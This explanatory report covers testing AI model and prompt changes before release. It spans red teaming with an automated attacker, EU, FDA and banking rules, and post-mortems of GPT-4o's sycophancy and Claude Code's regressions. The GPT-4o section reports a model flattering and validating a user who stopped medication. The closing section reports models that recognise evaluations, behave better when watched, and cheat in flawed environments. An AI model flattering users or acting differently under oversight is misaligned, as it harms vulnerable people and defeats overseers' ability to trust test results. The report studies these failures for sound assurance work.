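These results come from the company that built both the attacker and the defender, and GPT-5.6 had trained against the attacker that later tested it. A different attacker might do better. GPT-Red has had less training on image and multi-message attacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), human testers will continue to cover these. The retailer would need human testers too, since a dishonest customer usually has a whole conversation to build up a false story.

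### What a pass establishes

Random testing estimates the average chance that a message produces a wrong refund, while red teaming looks for the highest chance. Testing 300 conversations drawn at random from real traffic without a failure puts an upper limit of about 1% on the average. If the red team finds a message that produces a wrong refund 40% of the time, the highest chance is at least 40%. If the red team finds nothing, it can't put an upper limit on the highest chance, because the messages it tried aren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try.

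One working attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a red team can miss a weakness that a better attacker would find. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and the same ten data-theft tasks. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. A company that had tested only with GPT-5.5 would have passed the system on tasks where GPT-Red succeeded.

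A red team's access matters as well as its skill. In another experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker with a fixed number of tries succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when every try was independent. A red team that has two days and can't see the system prompt may miss problems that a patient customer finds in a month.

Even experts can fail to test a defence properly against attackers who adapt to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 published defences against inputs designed to fool machine learning models. The defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but had not pushed them far enough. The paper concluded that people have to tailor these attacks to each defence and can't automate the work. GPT-Red learned to tailor attacks to different models, which suggests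 that this is no longer entirely true, at least for prompt injection.

The retailer's pass therefore means that three testers, with access to the system prompt, found no way around the fixes in the time they had. As Kaur's calculation for red-team tests implied, this is strong evidence of safety only if testers like these would usually break an unsafe system. A pass also becomes weaker with time, which is why the invented record expires after 90 days. In OpenAI's experiments, attackers from late in training did better than early ones against almost every version of the defender, so a model that withstood an early attacker could fail against a later one without having changed.

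A pass can't mean that an attack is impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They suggest the more practical aim, borrowed from computer security, of making an attack cost more than it gains. Two weeks of skilled work isn't worthwhile for one $100 refund, but it is if the same trick works from 1,000 accounts and brings in $100,000. The condition on new accounts may therefore protect the retailer better than the $100 limit does.

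### The charge of theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and recent exercises in the AI industry, and found it unclear what the term "red teaming" covered. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that look protective without protecting much.

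They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Microsoft's scheme and a record like the retailer's serve the same purpose by making a team state what it tested, against whom and for how long. This answers the complaint about vagueness only if someone outside the team can read the record, but companies rarely publish theirs. Microsoft also reports that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in grading by model judges, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

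Another criticism is that red teams depend on the people they are checking. The Japanese guide asks for independent testers but has the product's manager allocate their budget and carry out the improvements. Some dependence is unavoidable, because testers need the manager's help to understand the system. But a manager worried about the findings can pay for a shorter test. At the retailer, the finance director could fund the testing instead, while the support manager supplies the information.

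Launch dates create similar pressure. The guide tells teams to consider the release schedule when checking that the scope and duration of testing are adequate. If development runs two weeks late, the easiest way to keep the date is to cut two weeks of testing. To avoid this, the guide recommends starting the risk analysis while the product is still being planned, when changes are easy to make. The retailer could also set a minimum testing time in advance, so that a late start delays the launch.

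The best reply to the charge that reviews are theatre would be evidence that they change what companies release. Microsoft gives some examples. Its red team and sensitive-use reviewers identified planted instructions as a key risk for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. The product team made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given permission. A review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, found that people often leave out important details, so the team designed it to ask follow-up questions. After a child-safety review of an image generator, the developers tightened a filter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

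These are Microsoft's own accounts of products it did release. The designers might have added the same protections without a review, and there is no comparison with similar products that skipped it. The examples make it plausible that review improves products, but they can't show how often it does or whether it ever stops a launch that executives want. Microsoft could help answer that by publishing how many cases it blocked, changed and approved unchanged.

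The retailer can check its own red team more directly by planting faults, as it would to test an automatic gate. Before an exercise, an engineer outside the team could switch off a payment check in the test copy and add four other weaknesses. If the testers find only one of the five, a clean report from them means little. If they find all five, the retailer has some reason to trust them, at least for the kinds of weakness its engineers thought to plant.

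## Which laws and standards require testing before a change?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring companies to test a prompt edit before release, but both have rules or guidance for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants or reading medical scans. The table shows the status of these rules and guidance in December 2026. FDA stands for the US Food and Drug Administration, and NIST for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

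| Rules | Which changes count | What testing | Who approves | If the company fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | unplanned changes that affect compliance, or a new purpose | a new conformity assessment | usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, withdrawal from sale | postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
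| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | no fixed list | evaluation, including adversarial testing | nobody in advance | fines up to the same limits | in force |
| US medical devices | changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | evidence in a new submission, or tests agreed in advance | the FDA | the device may become illegal to sell | in force |
| US banking guidance | material changes | depends on the risk | the bank | no penalty for ignoring the guidance itself | voluntary |
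| NIST generative AI profile | fine-tuning, adding retrieval, untested uses | suggested actions | the company | none | voluntary |

### When a prompt edit matters under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it does a listed task, such as assessing job applicants or borrowers, or if it forms part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a lift or a medical device. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on accuracy, data quality, record keeping and human oversight.

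These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and 2 August 2028 for products. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the European Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

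Once the duties apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The definition covers any kind of change, so a prompt edit can qualify. Suppose a hiring assistant summarises and ranks applications. Correcting a spelling mistake in its prompt would almost certainly not qualify, but adding "Be concise" might, if the shorter summaries left out the reasons for career breaks and the rankings became less accurate. The company can't tell from the edit alone whether the law requires a new assessment, so it has to test the change.

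CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the AI Office clarifies what counts as one, a cautious provider could use its first assessment to describe the prompt changes it expects to make and the tests for each, since the definition excludes planned changes. It is unclear how general that description can be.

For most systems already on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules will apply only after a significant change to their design. This gives a company with an old hiring tool a reason to delay a large improvement or describe it as minor.

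A company can also take on a provider's duties for a system it did not build. According to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, this can happen if the company puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the retailer had bought its support assistant from a supplier and added the line "Offer payment in instalments to customers who seem able to afford it." This could make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses. Datalawgy also says that, under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider otherwise promotes those uses.

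The retailer already has one duty under the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the transparency rules generally apply from 2 August 2026. These include a requirement that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. If the assistant introduces itself as an AI only because of an instruction in its prompt, deleting that instruction could break the law, so the introduction is a good candidate for a hard gate.

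### Fine-tuning and adversarial testing of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the retailer rents. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can become the provider of the modified version. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

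The retailer's training is far below the threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the retailer trains it three times over on the 5,000 examples in data set 6, each 500 tokens long, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. Training on one token takes about the same computing power in both cases, so the retailer uses about one two-millionth of the original amount. It would need roughly 670,000 times as much to reach a third. A prompt edit involves no training, so it can't cross this threshold.

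Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Steptoe points out that the July amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

This duty gives the retailer little assurance about its own prompt, because the provider tests the model before the retailer adds its instructions, documents and refund tool. Even when one company builds both the model and the application, testing the model alone can miss a fault in the prompt, such as the retired instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025.

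### Advance approval for medical devices

A US manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that changes often, the manufacturer can instead use a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises a set of future modifications as part of the first application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

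The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance is advisory, but the law requires authorisation. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact.

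Here is how a plan might look for an invented device that uses a language model to summarise heart recordings:

```
purpose:      drafts a summary of a heart recording for a
              cardiologist, who checks it against the recording
allowed:      1. reword prompt lines about layout
              2. add prompt lines to correct a known omission
              3. move to a newer version of the same model
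not allowed:  treatment advice, new groups of patients, new
              kinds of recording, use without a cardiologist
tests:        1,000 ordinary recordings, 300 with a
              life-threatening rhythm, labelled by cardiologists
limits:       no more than 2 points less accurate than the
              version the FDA authorised; no dangerous
              rhythm left out
impact:       a shorter summary may omit a finding; the tests
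              and the cardiologist's check reduce this risk
release:      tell hospitals what changed; keep the old version
if it fails:  no release under this plan
```

The manufacturer would have to choose the limits with the sample size in mind. Suppose a prompt edit changes the result on 6% of recordings without making the device better or worse overall. With 1,000 recordings, the manufacturer has a little over an 80% chance of showing that the new version is no more than two percentage points worse. With a one-point limit, it would need about 3,700 recordings for an 80% chance.

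Even if the new version reports all 300 dangerous rhythms, it could still miss about 1% of such rhythms in use, by the same 3/n rule that applied to the retailer's wrong refund promises. The cardiologist's check therefore has to stay off the plan's list of things the manufacturer can change.

Under the plan, the manufacturer compares every new version with the one the FDA authorised, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed over several edits. The manufacturer should also keep some recordings in reserve, so that it doesn't gradually fit the prompt to the test set.

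Changing the model is the hardest item to justify because a new version can alter every answer, and the FDA might well refuse to approve it in advance. But a manufacturer that rents its model may have little time to replace it. Anthropic gave users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months' notice of its retirement, while the FDA's target for an ordinary clearance is 90 days of review. Without advance approval, the provider could retire the device's model before the FDA cleared a replacement. The manufacturer could avoid this by running an open model on its own servers, where no provider can retire it.

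Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission. In the invented plan, adding "Suggest a dose" to the prompt would need one, even if the device passed every test, because the edit gives the device a new purpose. A manufacturer that released the edit without one could be selling the device illegally.

Precedents for language model devices are hard to look up. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, but in 2025 the list did not mark which ones used language models, so a manufacturer would have to read the summaries of individual devices to find them. The agency said it would explore ways to tag these devices.

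### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks have long had their models independently reviewed. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applies to complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default.

Under this guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, and how often it revalidates the model depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. If an urgent business need requires the bank to use a model before validation is finished, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The retailer's 24-hour emergency prompt change follows similar reasoning.

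Under the guidance, reviewers should provide "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The bank also remains responsible for validating a model it buys, even if the seller withholds the code and training data. In that case, the bank can still compare the model's outputs with what happened.

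All this would suit a language model application quite well, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers themselves have to sort out many of the concerns about AI.

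The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 2011 guidance at the same time. It said in its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

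In November the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including a bank's ordinary support chatbot.

The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could cause. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. For the same reason, a prompt line that lets a bank's assistant waive fees without staff approval deserves more scrutiny than one that changes its tone.

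According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, require approval at important stages, and document what the system is for, which data it can reach and which actions it can take. A prompt edit that alters any of these would probably count as a material change. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Examiners can ask a bank how it tests prompt changes, and a bank without a good answer may face a difficult examination, but the framework doesn't oblige it to run a particular test.

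### Voluntary guidance that covers prompts and documents

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024, contains more than 200 suggested actions for any organisation. One is to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it, after adding retrieval, or when using it for something the first tests did not cover. Others are to keep a history of test results, to avoid judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to have people who did not develop the system run exercises that collect human feedback on it. The suggestion on reassessment does not mention prompt edits, so an organisation could follow it and still rewrite its whole system prompt without retesting.

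The January 2026 proposal *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* closes that gap with a frozen regression suite that also runs after the prompt templates change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or leaked personal data, rather than changed wording.

The suite's triggers are still too few for the retailer. They leave out sampling settings, tool descriptions (which can strongly affect how often a model uses a tool) and, apparently, changes to filters. Document updates count only if they are "major", but a small edit can have a large effect, such as changing "14 days" to "30 days" in the returns policy.

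The proposal also suggests matching the amount of testing to the change. A new model supplier or a wider function might require the full test suite and a red-team exercise, while a minor prompt edit might need only some of the tests and closer monitoring afterwards. Different people should design, run and review the tests, and the organisation should decide beforehand which results would block a release.

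The framework is a sensible checklist, but there is little evidence yet that it works. It draws on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, and includes examples of what could go wrong there, such as mixing old and current workflows. It includes no defect rates from before and after adoption and, by its own account, has not been evaluated across several organisations. It also sets no pass marks, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same change.

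### Can a plan set limits on a prompt change?

Advance approval benefits patients by letting manufacturers correct faults sooner. If the invented heart device omits a particular finding, the manufacturer can add a line to the prompt, run the agreed tests and release the correction within days. If it had to wait 90 days for clearance, hospitals would have to use a device with a known fault or switch it off. A slow process can also discourage a manufacturer from fixing small faults at all.

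It is hard to specify in advance which prompt changes the manufacturer may make. A plan for an older kind of AI device might allow retraining the same image classifier on scans from two more scanner models, and an inspector can check the training records to see whether the manufacturer kept to that. Permission to "reword prompt lines about layout" is much vaguer. "Put urgent findings first" and "Use no more than five lines" both concern layout, but the second could remove the sixth finding. Such a limit can look harmless, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code did.

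A stricter plan could list the exact sentences the manufacturer may add or remove. An inspector could easily check this, but 20 optional sentences have more than a million combinations, and instructions can affect one another. The list also wouldn't help with unforeseen faults, which are the ones where a quick correction matters most.

A looser plan could allow any wording that passes the tests. This deals with new faults and avoids arguments about what counts as layout, but it blocks only the problems that the tests detect. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models never lowered an evaluation score. A medical summarizer could develop a more dangerous habit, such as describing uncertain findings with too much confidence, and still mention every finding on the test list.

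The looser plan seems the better basis for prompt changes, provided that the manufacturer also sets limits outside the prompt on what the device can do. If the software has no means of ordering a drug or sending a summary to a patient, no prompt can make it do so. The plan could also cap the number of edits allowed before the manufacturer must repeat the full assessment, and require the manufacturer to send the FDA a record of every edit, including failed ones. If most edits failed at the first attempt, the FDA would have good reason to narrow the plan.

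## Why have changes passed review and still failed in use?

OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in spring 2026 each released changes that had passed internal review. Both companies reversed the changes after users complained and published accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. In one example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

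OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several adjustments in one model, including better use of feedback and fresher data. Each adjustment had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the adjustments together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

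Changing the weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

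The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | how the model came across in conversation | some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | did not stop the launch |
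| Trial with a small number of users | thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned their work into release tests. It also had not told the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about tone and style.

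A basic test for sycophancy would have been fairly easy to write. OpenAI had already published a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which says they should not be sycophantic. As Georgetown Law notes, it also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can ask each question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the answer changes. The invented retailer could ask "How long do I have to return this?" and then "I have 60 days to return this, don't I?" Such pairs would not catch a model praising a bad plan, which needs its own test cases.

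The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well in the trial.

OpenAI now had good scores, satisfied users and a few uneasy testers. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. After an objection, the chance that the update is bad is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. That is too low to justify cancelling every such launch, but more than high enough to justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers.

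The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt used at launch may also have been part of the cause, though OpenAI mentions the prompt only as a remedy. Georgetown Law quotes an X post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

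### What OpenAI has changed since

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some launches and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

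In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders could not check these promises. OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, and it was still unclear who had authorised the update.

OpenAI's later system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, address part of this criticism. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists hallucinations, health and deception among the baseline safety tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This tests the model on real requests, although OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully.

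OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users, designed to bring out failures on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The test grades every reply, not just the last. It is probably the most relevant of these tests to the GPT-4o failure, because flattery that seems harmless in one reply can do damage over an hour of conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say what score would have stopped the launch.

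OpenAI now publishes tests for smaller updates too. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update and includes tests of mental health, hallucinations and alignment. The published testing is now much broader than what OpenAI described in 2025, but outsiders still can't tell from it whether a warning from a few uneasy testers would delay a launch.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic traced more than a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

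| Change | In use in 2026 | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | shorter waits | users noticed weaker answers |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour's break | March 26 to April 10 | faster, cheaper return to a session | a bug kept clearing it |
| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | less text | worse coding |

Each change affected different users at different times, and two of the faults overlapped for 12 days. As a result, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

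Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. When users complained about the answers, the company added notices explaining how to raise the setting. Most people left it alone, so being able to change it made little difference.

The bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. By then its servers would have dropped their temporary copy of the conversation and would have to process it again, which costs less when the history is shorter. But the program cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude worked, it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it repeated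 itself and picked odd tools. The clearing also kept the servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff trials. A test could expose the bug only if it included a long break and then continued for several turns, because the first reply after the break was supposed to lose the old reasoning. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

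Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which the testers already knew about, and a reviewer that raised 50 false alarms for each real bug could also have found it.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. The limit was meant to restrain the new model, which writes more than its predecessor. Weeks of testing missed a 3% drop that later appeared on only one evaluation in a broader set, which the company ran while investigating complaints. A single drop among many evaluations can easily be chance. Finding it with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 makes chance less likely, but Anthropic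 doesn't say how many evaluations or test cases it ran.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to limit instructions written for one model to that model. It also promised to have more employees use the exact version that customers get, and to give changes that might make the product less capable a longer trial and a gradual release.

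### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the harmful line by ablation (removing lines and testing the prompt without them), as xAI had done with Grok's prompt, and plans to keep testing each line this way. Ablation can find faults that reviewers miss when they approve changes separately, because it starts from the whole prompt.

Suppose the invented retailer adds two lines in the same month, "Be concise" and "Begin by confirming the customer's order". The share of good replies might be:

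| | Without the order line | With the order line |
|---|---|---|
| Without "Be concise" | 90% | 90% |
| With "Be concise" | 90% | 84% |

Adding either line alone to the prompt leaves the score at 90. With both, the confirmation takes up most of a short reply, the exceptions to the returns policy drop out, and the score falls to 84. Two colleagues who each tested one line against the old prompt would both approve their changes. The interaction is the score with both lines, minus the scores with each line alone, plus the score with neither, or 84 − 90 − 90 + 90 = −6 points.

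Ablation, which removes one line at a time from the finished prompt, detects two lines that lower the score only when both are present, because removing either one raises the score from 84% back to 90%. But each line then appears to cause a six-point loss, 12 points in total, when the prompt lost only six. Ablation can also miss a harmful instruction that appears twice. If the prompt contains both "Be concise" and "Keep replies short", removing either may change nothing because the other still applies.

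Testing every combination of lines is impractical, and measuring interactions between lines takes more data. With separate test cases for each version, the retailer would need four versions instead of two, and twice as many cases per version, to detect an interaction as large as a simple difference between two versions. It is more practical to test the complete new prompt against the baseline and, only if the score falls, remove lines one at a time and then in likely pairs.

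Anthropic says that its length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes" but doesn't identify those changes, so readers can't tell whether the limit would have been safe alone. At OpenAI, interactions between changes explain only why the separate tests had looked good. The company also tested the combined model, but missed the fault because it wasn't measuring sycophancy.

### Which failures would a larger test suite have prevented?

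| Cause | Where it occurred | Would more tests have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No test measured the fault | GPT-4o's sycophancy | only tests of that fault |
| Managers overrode a warning | GPT-4o | no |
| Tests covered too few kinds of task | Claude Code's length limit | yes |
| Changes interacted | GPT-4o, the length limit | only tests of the full combination |
| Staff used a different version | Claude Code's reasoning bug | only on the customers' version |
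| The fault needed a rare state | the same bug | only tests that recreate the state |
| The company accepted the loss | lower reasoning effort | no |

The length limit is the clearest argument for a larger test suite, because a broader set of tests did find the drop. In the other cases, more tests of the same kind would not have helped. If none of the retailer's 1,000 test conversations includes an hour's break, another 9,000 like them won't reveal a bug that appears only after one. An engineer could cover that situation with a single test that sets the clock forward and continues for five turns.

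Having staff use the customers' version would probably have helped less than Anthropic's list of remedies suggests. The display change hid the reasoning bug even when staff tested builds meant for release, so they also needed a session in the right state to see the bug.

The evidence for these causes varies in strength. Anthropic identified the faulty code behind the reasoning bug. OpenAI said only that each of its adjustments "may have played a part", and it published no experiment that removed them one at a time. Georgetown Law's brief suggests a further cause, noting that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing that same month. A hurried team is probably less likely to invent a new test, but the brief does not connect the cuts to this update.

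The Grok incidents of 2025 don't belong in any of these rows because the changes either had no proper review or bypassed it.

### Models that recognise a test

A well-designed test can also miss a fault if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and had told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone within months from almost never showing this awareness to nearly matching American ones.

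Researchers usually measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed many. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 51% of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

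Models recognize a test less often when it is built from real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, with simulated tool responses. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. So models can sometimes tell even a replay of real tasks from the original.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI used the replays to check whether recognising tests explained GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. The awareness that the models mentioned therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't detect recognition that a model doesn't write down, which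 Mowshowitz believes also occurs in GPT-6 Astra.

More direct evidence comes from telling a model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 did cheat in a separate programming task with flawed scoring, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

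For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a model judge linked a specific choice by the model to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse.

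OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself. Such reasoning may lead a model to behave better than usual if it believes someone is checking its conduct, or to be careless if it thinks it is in a toy environment and expects no real consequences.

Models that behave better when they recognise a test could mislead a company that is switching models. Suppose two models wrongly promise refunds in 1% of real conversations and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.2% of tests they recognise. If the old model recognises 10% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.92%. If the new one recognises half, its measured rate is 0.60%. The new model would appear to make about a third fewer wrong promises, but customers would receive as many as before.

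In most ordinary product tests, the risk that the model will recognize the test and change its behavior is small. A test question about returning headphones can be word for word what a customer would write, so the model has no obvious reason to answer it differently. When the retailer compares two prompts on one model, any recognition will usually affect both scores about equally, unless the new prompt mentions testing. Nothing in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts suggests that recognition played a part in the GPT-4o or Claude Code failures, which have simpler explanations.

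Whether the assistant recognises a test matters more when the test gives it a chance to do something forbidden, such as approving a refund for "Test Customer 1" without an order. To make tests harder to recognise, the retailer can use realistic names and replay real conversations with personal details replaced. It can also run a sample of these tests with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the line changes the results, the test scores are a poor guide to what the assistant does with real customers. If the results stay the same, the model may behave consistently, or it may have recognised the test even without the line.

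### The failures nobody publishes

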